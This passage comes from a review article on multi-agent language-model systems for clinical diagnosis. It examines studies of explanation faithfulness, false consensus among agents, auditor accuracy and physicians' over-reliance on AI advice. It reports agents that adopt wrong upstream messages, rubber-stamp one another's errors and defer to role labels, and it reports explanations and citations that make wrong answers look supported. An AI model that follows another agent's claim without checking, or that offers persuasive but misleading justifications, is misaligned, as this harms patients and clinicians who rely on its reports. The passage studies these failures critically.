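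This test handles some of the problems with deletion better. The second patient comes from real data and differs from the first in one or two features, so the comparison doesn't rely on text with a piece removed. Redundant clues don't count against an explanation either. If a model explains that either asthma or an inhaler is enough to rule out adenosine, a reader can correctly predict that removing one of them won't change the answer. The researchers also measured how unstable the answers were for two of the models. Instability accounted for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for Qwen3-32B and about a seventh for Gemma 3 27B.

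Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes achieved about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that any competent model would give for that answer, and a model's own explanation adds only two to four percentage points. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the next case wrong. A hospital committee might learn something about a system by reading many such explanations, but a physician cannot tell whether a particular explanation is misleading.

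### From one model to a team

The three medical studies tested single models (Bolla and colleagues, Afolabi and colleagues) or single agents (Roy and colleagues), not teams of agents, so their percentages are not failure rates for ArgMed-Agents or DrugAgent. But the agents in these teams are language models too, and there is no reason to assume that assigning a model a role, such as cardiologist, makes its explanations more faithful.

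Redundancy is a bigger problem in a team because agents copy facts to one another. In the invented team, the asthma appears in the patient's record, in the passage that the retrieval agent fetched and in the critic's objection. If researchers delete it only from the specialist's input, the critic's objection will reintroduce it. To test whether the asthma affected the team's answer, they would have to remove both it and the inhaler before the planner reads the case.

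Researchers can also test a team in a way they can't test a single answer, because the team's intermediate steps are separate messages that they can edit. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this idea to a single model that fills in a checklist before making a decision. The researchers keep the original question, change the checklist so that a different decision should follow, and see whether the model's decision changes. In the invented team, researchers could replace the critic's objection with "no concerns" and change nothing else. If the specialist still switches to verapamil, the objection wasn't needed for the switch, even if it looks decisive in the transcript.

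Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, using pairs of agents on non-medical tasks such as writing database queries. In the most relevant comparisons, the researchers gave the second agent the evidence it needed and hid, showed or reversed the first agent's message. The second agent solved 2,667 items without the message but got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong after seeing it, usually because the message was wrong. Here the researchers did control for re-asking. On the database task, GPT-4o-mini got 17 previously correct answers wrong when it saw the message and only 2 when it answered again without it.

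The reasoning traces from that study give reason for caution when reading a team's transcript. In a sample of 60 traces from cases where the second agent followed the message, it typically cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference, which suggests that the gap in the radiology pilot may be due more to how the finding was delivered than to the radiologist's title.

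Testing a single reason properly requires repeated runs. A hospital could give the team the woman's case 20 times as written and 20 times without the asthma and the inhaler. If the team recommends verapamil 19 times with them and 6 times without, the asthma mattered. If the counts are 19 and 18, the report's main reason had almost no effect on the choice. Testing one reason for one patient this way takes 40 runs of a five-agent system. The hospital can't do that while her heart is beating 194 times a minute, but it could quite feasibly test a sample of cases before installing the software.

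## Does agreement among agents mean that the evidence was checked?

A physician who can't run a case 40 times may look for a quicker sign that an answer is sound, such as agreement among the agents. How strongly their agreement supports the answer depends on whether they make mistakes independently, as with CASSIA's validator. If the specialist, the critic and the writer all choose verapamil, it can look as if three reviewers have considered the asthma even when none has.

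Suppose three agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of the questions, and the answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they share a model, and half of each agent's errors are shared by all three. They then agree more often, on 73% of the questions, but the answer they agree on is right less often, 86% of the time.

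*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised, examines how agents reach agreement. Using a method they call MedAgentAudit, Zhu, Gu and colleagues ran six published team designs on 14,400 cases while another AI looked for signs that the discussion was going wrong.

### Six teams against one model

None of the six designs is among the nine in the Mayo Clinic review. In each run, a single language model played every role in the team. For text questions, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and the small Qwen-3 8B. For questions about images, they replaced DeepSeek with GLM-4.6V and Qwen-3 with its visual version, Qwen-3VL. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

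The questions were all multiple choice, 100 from each of six datasets. The text datasets were MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA, which has harder exam questions with ten options. PathVQA uses pathology images, while VQA-RAD and SLAKE use X-rays and other scans. Each model also answered the same questions alone. The table combines the results across models and datasets.

| Design | How it reaches an answer | Text | Images |
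|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Answers directly | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| ColaCare | Doctors with fixed roles answer, one agent combines their views, and the doctors review the result until they agree | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| MAC | General experts debate until a supervisor sees a consensus | 68.6% | 80.1% |
| HealthcareAgent | One analysis, then reviews for ethics, emergencies and errors | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| MDAgents | Easy cases go to one agent, harder ones to a team | 68.5% | 79.6% |
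| MedAgents | Like ColaCare, but recruits specialists for each case | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| ReConcile | Agents read one another's answers, revise their own, and vote | 68.7% | 78.6% |

Overall, the single models were right 73.7% of the time and the teams between 70.2% and 74.3%. Except for HealthcareAgent's lower score, these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The teams also had an advantage, because the researchers told the single models to answer directly and concisely, while a team could spend several rounds on the same question.

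The results varied by benchmark and by underlying model. Five of the six designs beat the single models on MedXpertQA, where those models scored only 40.5%, but all six did worse than the single models on PubMedQA and PathVQA. No team running on GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.2 alone on either kind of question. Teams running on Gemini-3-Flash usually beat Gemini-3-Flash alone, but by at most seven questions in 300.

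Two of the designs were not fully tested. MDAgents sent about 80% of its cases to a single agent, so its score is weak evidence about teamwork. ReConcile is designed for a group of different models, but here it used copies of one model.

### Ten kinds of failure

Zhu and colleagues also studied the discussions, because accuracy doesn't show whether a team checked anything. They collected 3,600 logs and had GPT-5.2 label the errors in 720 of them. Two clinical experts merged these labels into ten types. Two experts then independently annotated another 360 logs and found no new types of error.

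The auditor, an agent running on Gemini-3-Flash, read each team's messages at set points and judged whether a particular failure had occurred, but did not intervene.

| Stage | Failure | Cases checked | Cases with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | States something the case doesn't support | 12,451 | 16.63% |
| | Ignores or misuses the image or text provided | 12,451 | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Team lacks the right kind of specialist | 2,871 | 22.71% |
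| | Reply lacks the specialist reasoning its role calls for | 12,451 | 42.73% |
| | Repeats earlier views without adding anything | 9,815 | 98.42% |
| | Leaves conflicting claims unresolved | 9,815 | 9.33% |
| Decision | Wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 10,056 | 5.11% |
| | Defers to a role label | 10,056 | 28.76% |
| | Ignores contradictions between the reasons for an answer | 10,056 | 5.48% |
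| | Reverses itself between rounds without new information | 545 | 18.53% |

The number of cases differs because not every design includes every step. For example, a team can reverse its decision only if it goes through a second round, and few teams did. The auditor also skipped the cases that MDAgents gave to a single agent.

### A label that became a clamp

A MAC team running on Qwen-3VL discussed a PathVQA question about whether a photograph shows the petrous part of the temporal bone, a dense ridge at the base of the skull.

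In the first round, one agent chose the correct option but misdescribed the photograph. It called the scene a "surgical exposure" and a white rectangle a "surgical clamp", but the photograph shows a post-mortem specimen and the rectangle is a specimen label. The auditor flagged the description as unsupported. The other agents did not correct it in the discussion that followed, and the team unanimously settled on the wrong option.

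A physician who saw only the final vote would see no sign of a problem, and neither would someone who checked only the agent's first answer, which was right. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the imaginary clamp changed the decision. This is plausible, but they did not rerun the case with the label correctly described, so the agents may have changed their answers for another reason.

Misreadings like this occur mostly with images. The auditor found unsupported statements in 36% of VQA-RAD cases and 3.5% of MedQA cases. On images, the rate was 58% for Qwen-3VL, 34% for GLM-4.6V, 15% for GPT-5.2 and 8% for Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini's rate may be too low because the auditor is the same model and may share its misreadings.

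### What counts as a review

Repetition is by far the most common failure. In one PubMedQA case, the question is whether using ultrasound before inserting the needle makes it easier to place a catheter in the internal jugular vein. In the study, ultrasound made no difference for the 188 patients whose vein visibly widened with breathing. It helped only the other 52, so the reference answer is "maybe".

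All three specialists answered "yes" because of the 52 patients. The agent playing a radiologist then reviewed the combined answer and agreed with it. It repeated the point about the 52 patients and added some general remarks about guidelines, but never mentioned that most patients had not benefited. The final answer was a unanimous "yes", which was wrong.

A review can also lead an agent to recheck the evidence. In another case, the agents had to decide whether a study showed that intubation works less well in a helicopter. One agent first said no, because the difference in success rates was not statistically significant. During the review it went back to the study and changed its answer to yes, arguing that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the oesophagus, and that speed matters as well as placement.

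The figure of 98.42% makes such reviews look rarer than they are. A case counts as a failure if repetition occurs once, however many useful reviews it also contains. When the auditor's individual checks are counted instead, the rate is 86.89%. If a failure has probability *p* at each of *n* independent checks, the share of cases with at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The auditor checked each HealthcareAgent case four times for specialist reasoning and found it missing in 41.7% of checks. The formula gives 88% as the share of cases with at least one such failure, and the published figure is 91%. Rates per case therefore make a design with more steps look worse, even if each step is just as good.

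Repetition isn't much help in judging a particular answer either. It occurred in nearly every case, and the teams got almost three quarters of their cases right, so it must have accompanied far more right answers than wrong ones. An agent that agrees with a correct answer may have little to add. But the high rate of repetition does show that agents rarely recheck the evidence when they approve another agent's answer.

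Some teams also lacked the expertise that their job titles suggest. On PathVQA, the systems that select their own specialist agents picked unsuitable ones in 79% of cases. For a microscope slide of the cervix, MedAgents chose a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

### Following the label or the majority

At the decision stage, the most common failure is accepting a claim because of the role of the agent that made it. In one case involving a pelvic CT scan, two specialists stood by their answer in the second round, but the agent that combined the views followed the one labelled as a radiologist. Deferring to a radiologist is often sensible in a hospital, but in these teams the label gives an agent no additional training or experience.

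Counting votes is no safer. In a VQA-RAD case, the radiology agent correctly identified the brain's fluid-filled ventricles as enlarged, but two other agents called them normal and the team adopted their answer. Deferring to the radiology agent would have given the right answer here, but neither rule is a substitute for checking the scan again.

This kind of suppression is fairly rare. Across ColaCare, HealthcareAgent, MAC and MedAgents, the auditor found 481 cases, while the teams gave 2,585 wrong answers. Unless the auditor missed many cases, suppressed minorities account for less than a fifth of the errors. Showing dissent to clinicians, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, would help in those cases, but not when every agent is wrong.

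Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, as separate models often do. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same option using conflicting rules for how spread to the lymph nodes affects a cancer's stage. The agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

### Does deference grow as the discussion continues?

Zhu and colleagues report that deference to role labels becomes more common with each round. The auditor found it in 35.30% of first-round summaries, 63.23% of second-round summaries and 68.75% of third-round summaries. Nearly all of these summaries come from ColaCare and MedAgents, which stop as soon as the reviewing agents agree.

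The groups are therefore very different. The first round had 4,802 summaries, the second had 310 and the third had 96. The cases that reached the third round were those on which the agents kept disagreeing, and they were probably harder. An agent that can't interpret a scan may rely on a job title from the start.

The published counts are compatible with no growth. The auditor flagged 1,695 summaries in the first round and 66 of 96 in the third, and those 66 cases could all have been flagged in the first round too.

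The mix of questions and models is easier to rule out as an explanation. Image questions, which produce more deference, make up about half of the summaries in every round. The rate also rose between the first and second rounds for every model, on both text and images, although one of those comparisons rests on only three second-round summaries. The difficulty of the individual cases could still explain the rise. The researchers could test this by looking up the first-round result for the 96 cases that reached round three, or by making every team complete three rounds.

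The same problem affects their figures for unresolved conflicts. In MedAgents, these rise from 4.7% in the first review to 76.4% in the second round's analysis, but that round takes place only if the agents disagreed in the first.

### How reliable is the auditor?

To check the auditor, clinical experts judged 400 steps, with three experts to each step. For every type of failure, the sample included 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it hadn't. By majority vote, the experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found 6 failures among the 200 unflagged steps.

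Zhu and colleagues report that, on average, the auditor flagged 96.5% of real failures (sensitivity) and left 80.8% of sound steps unflagged (specificity). Both figures depend on the mix of steps in the sample. The researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps, but when a failure is rare, nearly all steps are unflagged.

The auditor flagged ignored contradictions in 735 of 15,601 steps. The estimates below apply the error rates from the 40 sampled steps to all 15,601.

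| | In the sample | In all steps (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, real failure | 17 | 625 |
| Flagged, false alarm | 3 | 110 |
| Not flagged, real failure | 1 | 743 |
| Not flagged, no failure | 19 | 14,123 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 46% |
| Specificity | 86% | 99% |

The auditor missed one failure in the sample of 20, which scales up to 743 missed failures in the full data, so the auditor may have caught fewer than half of these failures. This estimate is very rough, because with one miss in 20, the full data could contain anywhere from about 20 to 3,700 missed failures.

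What does carry over from such a sample, if the steps in it are typical, is how often the experts confirmed a flag and how often they found a failure in an unflagged step. If the auditor flags a share *f* of all steps, the experts confirm a share *c* of the flags, and a share *m* of the unflagged steps contain a failure, the true rate is

*fc* + (1 − *f*)*m*

| Failure | Steps flagged | Flags confirmed | Failures in unflagged steps | Estimated true rate |
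|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 86.9% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75% |
| Deference to a role label | 27.0% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18% |
| Missing specialist reasoning | 17.7% | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 11% |
| Unsupported statement | 10.4% | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 16% |
| Ignored contradiction | 4.7% | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9% |
| Suppressed correct minority | 4.7% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3% |

Repetition remains very common after this correction, but the rates of the rarer failures are much less certain. No failures were found in 20 unflagged steps, but even if 14% of such steps contained one, a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in 20. The true rate of suppressed minority views could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 16% of steps.

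The experts also disagreed among themselves, most of all about failures in decision-making. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.41 to 0.50 for deference, ignored contradictions and suppressed minority opinions, and 0.61 to 0.76 for the other failures.

### Forcing the agents to disagree

One remedy for agents that agree too easily is to order one of them to object. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested this on 302 published cases. GPT-5.1 played every role and also graded the diagnoses, giving full credit for an exact match and half credit for a closely related disease.

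| Design | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Gives one diagnosis | 48.5% |
| Hierarchy | A resident lists three diagnoses, a senior resident keeps two, and an attending physician picks one | 50.0% |
| Collaboration | A pathologist, an internist and a radiologist work separately, and a chairman combines their views | 49.8% |
| Debate | A critic attacks the first diagnosis, its proposer defends it, and a judge decides | 27.3% |

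The hierarchy outscored the single agent by the equivalent of fewer than five cases out of 302. The debate did far worse than either. Its critic had to find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis was, so it objected to correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. The correct disease came up in 44% of the debates, but the judge often rejected it. Almasoud puts this loss at 16.7 points, the difference between 44% and the debate's score of 27.3%. The real number of rejections may be higher, because the 27.3% includes half credit for diagnoses that were only close.

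The judge may also have had less information than the chairman of the collaborative team. Almasoud describes the chairman as seeing the patient's data along with the opinions, while the judge reviews the proposal, the critique and the rebuttal. If the judge didn't see the patient's data, it could decide only which argument sounded better. Objections, like agreement, are of little use unless somebody checks them against the patient's record.

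The results also varied by type of disease. For example, all three teams beat the single agent on bone diseases. Almasoud suggests choosing a design to suit the case, but the 33 categories average only nine cases each, so much of this variation is probably due to chance.

### When a team does better

The strongest results for a team come from *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026). During the discussion, specialist agents test the evidence by editing a copy of the case, for instance by removing a symptom, and measuring how much the model's confidence in a diagnosis changes. Suppose the model's probability for appendicitis falls from 80% to 35% when pain in the lower right abdomen is removed. The other specialists can see from this 45-point drop how heavily the diagnosis depends on that pain. Researchers use similar deletions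 to test explanations after a decision, but here the agents can use the result while they are still deciding.

You et al. tested the method with seven models on two sets of emergency department cases and one set of published case reports. With every model, its average accuracy was higher than that of MAC, MDAgents, MedAgents and several ways of prompting a single model. With Llama-3.1-8B, specialists' revisions corrected more wrong diagnoses than they introduced.

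Llama-3.1-8B improved by 13.2% (apparently percentage points) over writing out its reasoning alone, but its average was still only 39.0%. The small medical model m1, which already did well with simple prompts, improved by 2.2%. The method helped Llama little on appendicitis, which is easy to recognise, and more in cardiology, neurology and oncology.

A simpler method sometimes scored higher than the team. On one of the emergency sets, the small model medgemma scored 26.7% alone with five worked examples in its prompt, compared with 22.5% with the team. The reference diagnoses in that set are broad, such as fever of unspecified cause, and the examples showed the model how specific its answers should be.

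Some of the team's advantage may also come from extra computation. One of the single-model methods uses three separate lines of reasoning, but that still requires much less computation than several rounds of discussion with edited cases.

A team therefore seems most likely to help when the underlying model is weak or the case is hard, and when the agents add a step that a single answer lacks, such as testing a finding. Weaker models gained more accuracy from MAI-DxO's panel than o3 did, but Qwen-3 was the weakest text model in MedAgentAudit and most of the designs didn't improve it. Building the team from different models may be the most direct way to make agents' errors less alike, but the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Almasoud didn't test this.

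## Do explanations help clinicians rely on the right answers?

When agents approve one another's mistakes, the physician who reads their report may be the last person able to catch the errors. An explanation helps only if it makes the physician doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a correct output. An explanation that makes a physician trust every output more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

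Suppose a physician and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 and the physician in 40. Without an explanation, the physician follows the AI half the time, whether or not it is right.

| Explanation (invented) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Makes all advice more persuasive | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 56 |
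| Helps to tell right from wrong | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 80 |

The merely persuasive explanation still leads to more right decisions, because this AI is right more often than the physician when they disagree. But the physician also accepts 12 more wrong recommendations. If a study reported only trust or average accuracy, that explanation would look like a success.

### Three physicians and 315 cases

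The study that supplied the case of the woman with palpitations is mainly about trust. In June 2025, Yan and colleagues tested three AI setups on 315 cases from examinations, textbooks and similar sources, each of which required an image. The setups were OpenAI's o3 with tools such as web search and image analysis, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o, which answered without showing its reasoning. All three are now outdated.

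Three physicians, who did not know which model had produced what, compared the reasoning traces of the two versions of o3 and preferred the tool-using version's trace in 84.1% of cases. They also ranked the three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and put the tool-using model first in 48.9%.

Physicians most often preferred the agent's trace because it cited literature or guidelines (119 of 265 cases). When they rejected the trace, their usual complaint was that the agent kept searching or criticising its own work without making progress.

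Yan and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever a wrong answer ranked first, and under-reliance whenever a correct answer did not. They report over-reliance of 23.9% with tools and 27.4% without, and under-reliance of 4.6% and 52.9%. These percentages have different denominators, which can be worked out from the published counts:

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 110 | 70 |
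| Correct but not ranked first | 5 | 37 |
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong but ranked first | 49 | 67 |
| Share of first-ranked answers that were wrong | 49 of 154 (32%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

(The paper gives the model without tools 101 first places, one more than these counts allow.)

The 23.9% is the chance that a wrong answer came first. A physician who has decided to trust an answer needs to know the reverse, the chance that a trusted answer is wrong, which was about 32% for the tool-using model.

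The tool-using model was right in only 110 cases, but physicians preferred its trace in 265, so at least 155 of the preferred traces (58%) led to a wrong answer.

### What a ranking can't show

Physicians had to rank exactly one answer first in every case, even if all three were wrong. The two versions of o3 gave a combined 180 correct answers, so both were wrong in at least 135 cases. Physicians ranked GPT-4o first in only 60 cases, so in at least 75 cases they ranked a wrong answer from o3 first when neither version of o3 was right. These cases make up most of the 116 recorded instances of over-reliance. Unless GPT-4o was right, the physician was choosing the best of three wrong answers and may not have trusted any of them.

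The under-reliance figures have the opposite problem. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could be ranked first, and the study counted the other as a correct answer rejected. Based on the published counts, all 37 "rejected" answers from the model without tools could have been ranked below an equally correct answer from the model with tools.

Yan and colleagues found that the tool-using model led to significantly fewer errors of trust overall, mostly because there was less under-reliance. The difference in over-reliance, 23.9% against 27.4%, could be due to chance.

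Accuracy was also measured loosely. The models could name up to five answers, and another AI, Gemini 3 Flash, marked a response correct if it included the reference answer. The tool-using traces came from the ChatGPT website and the others from OpenAI's programming interface. Yan and colleagues say this introduced no bias, but physicians could easily recognise a trace full of searches, and its presentation may have influenced them.

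The study measured what physicians said they would adopt, because they did not diagnose or treat anyone in it. It tested one agent with tools, not a team of agents. It is good evidence that physicians like to see searches and citations, but weak evidence that seeing them improves decisions.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments that plant errors in the advice measure over-reliance more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

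| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers chose the 30% error rate, so the study shows how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would receive it.

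Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

Language models have the same effect, even on physicians who know the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult correct recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given the errors scored 14 percentage points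 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

That is an average over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

### With the reasoning and without it

None of these studies shows whether an explanation would have helped. To test that, researchers have to give some clinicians only the AI's answer and others the answer with its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases that included scans, either unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

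| Output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

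Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They did better because they were somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses and because the advice itself was better. GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step.

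Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove that second advantage. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

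The ranked list with reasons did poorly, even though it seems to leave more possibilities open than a single answer does. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes a physician feel that nothing is missing. Many agent systems, including DeepRare, present their results as this kind of list.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians diagnosed each patient first on their own, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. Seeing the list significantly improved their scores, mainly among physicians who were not blood specialists. Seeing the reasoning added no significant gain.

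The reasoning also didn't help physicians when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. Their answers rarely improved in those cases, either before or after they read the reasoning. Such a list gave them little to improve with, but reasoning with visible weaknesses might have led some of them to consider other diagnoses. The study was small, and because the reasoning always came last, the physicians may already have made up their minds.

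*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two earlier studies that point to the same conclusion. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors.

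### When a citation seems to support the answer

The physicians in Yan and colleagues' study liked citations most, and a later experiment shows how citations can help and mislead. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which answers questions about skin disease. One language model plans the searches and repeats them until it rates the evidence as sufficient, and another writes the answer with links to its sources.

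Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The physicians' view of the citations made a large difference when they and CORA disagreed:

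| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, about two thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their answer. Chanda and colleagues suspect the cause was passages that were on topic but didn't establish the claim. Tests of DeepRare's and HEG-TKG's references found the same problem.

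The citations may not have caused physicians to change their minds. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged the cited passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the answers without citations, and they acknowledge that reconsidering the decision might by itself explain part of the gain. The 34.8% figure is also based on only 23 decisions.

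The same table shows that under-reliance was the more common error. Physicians failed to adopt CORA's correct answer 61 times and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from CORA 17 times. They would have scored higher on these questions by accepting CORA's answer whenever they disagreed with it. Always deferring would be dangerous with a less accurate system or with patients unlike those in the questions, and these counts don't reflect how harmful each error would be. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an explanation only by how much it increases scepticism.

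### Timing, time and a second signal

The timing of advice may matter as well as its content. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a single agent that searches PubMed, on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then revised their diagnoses after reading PULSE's output. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

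Another three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. They were about as accurate as the first group but agreed with PULSE much less, doing better than PULSE on more cases than the first group did, and worse on more cases too. Early advice might leave more room for independent judgment, but the groups were small and consisted of different people. Both groups saw PULSE's full output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

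Another approach is to tell physicians how likely each piece of advice is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation with a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

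Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Still, the improvement occurred when half of the advice was wrong, and it came from warning physicians about the answer instead of giving them reasons to accept it.

There is less evidence about how explanations affect clinicians' time. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians took 519 seconds per case with access to a language model and 565 without it, but the difference was not significant. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher but needed more time. Neither result shows how much time the explanation itself adds. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment,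 the step-by-step version averaged 189 words, three times as long as the plain output, and a full transcript from a team of agents would be much longer.

### Has anyone tested a team's explanations?

The closest study to date, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes g-AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with three agents. One interviews the patient, another stops the first from giving medical advice, and the third writes a note with possible diagnoses, a justification and a plan. An experienced physician then reviews the note alongside the full transcript, edits the note, and decides whether to send the patient a message with the results.

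Patient actors played 60 scenarios. The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in four of them (6.7%), made them worse in 13 (21.7%), and did neither in the other 43. Physicians who reviewed notes by human clinicians, without knowing who had written them, improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of scenarios.

One reason may be that g-AMIE's work needed less correction, since its first diagnosis was right in about 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% and 63% for the two groups of clinicians. But independent raters judged that in most cases the reviewing physicians had not edited the notes appropriately. The physicians also tended to shorten g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the justification for the diagnoses, which left no explanation in the record for whoever treated the patient next.

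Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study, but slightly more than they spent reviewing the clinicians' notes. No group in Vedadi and colleagues' study reviewed the notes without the justifications, so it doesn't show whether the justifications helped anyone catch an error.

*AI-Based EMG Reporting* describes a randomised trial of INSPIRE, a multi-agent tool that drafts reports on nerve and muscle tests. Neurologists who used the tool found it difficult, and their reports were no better than those of colleagues who worked without it. On its own, the tool performed much worse than the neurologists. This trial didn't measure the effect of the explanations separately either.

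Other studies, like the one by EMAI's developers, asked clinicians to rate explanations but did not measure whether the explanations led to better decisions. In a study by You and colleagues, two physicians compared 12 pairs of reasoning traces and described those from a single model as more repetitive and more often wrong than those from the multi-agent team. The physicians did not use the traces to diagnose a patient.

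None of these studies measured whether a multi-agent system's explanations help clinicians catch its errors. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of physicians the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and showing only one group the agents' messages and sources. In one case, the retrieval agent could leave the asthma out of its summary, and the researchers would count how many physicians in each group still refused to give adenosine.

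A study needs many wrong recommendations to test whether explanations help physicians reject them. Suppose physicians accept 30% of wrong recommendations without an explanation and 20% with one. Researchers would need about 290 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and more if each physician makes several of the decisions. Spitzer and colleagues had 92 such decisions with step-by-step reasoning and 120 with the plain output, so they could have missed an improvement of that size.

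## What records and powers does human oversight need?

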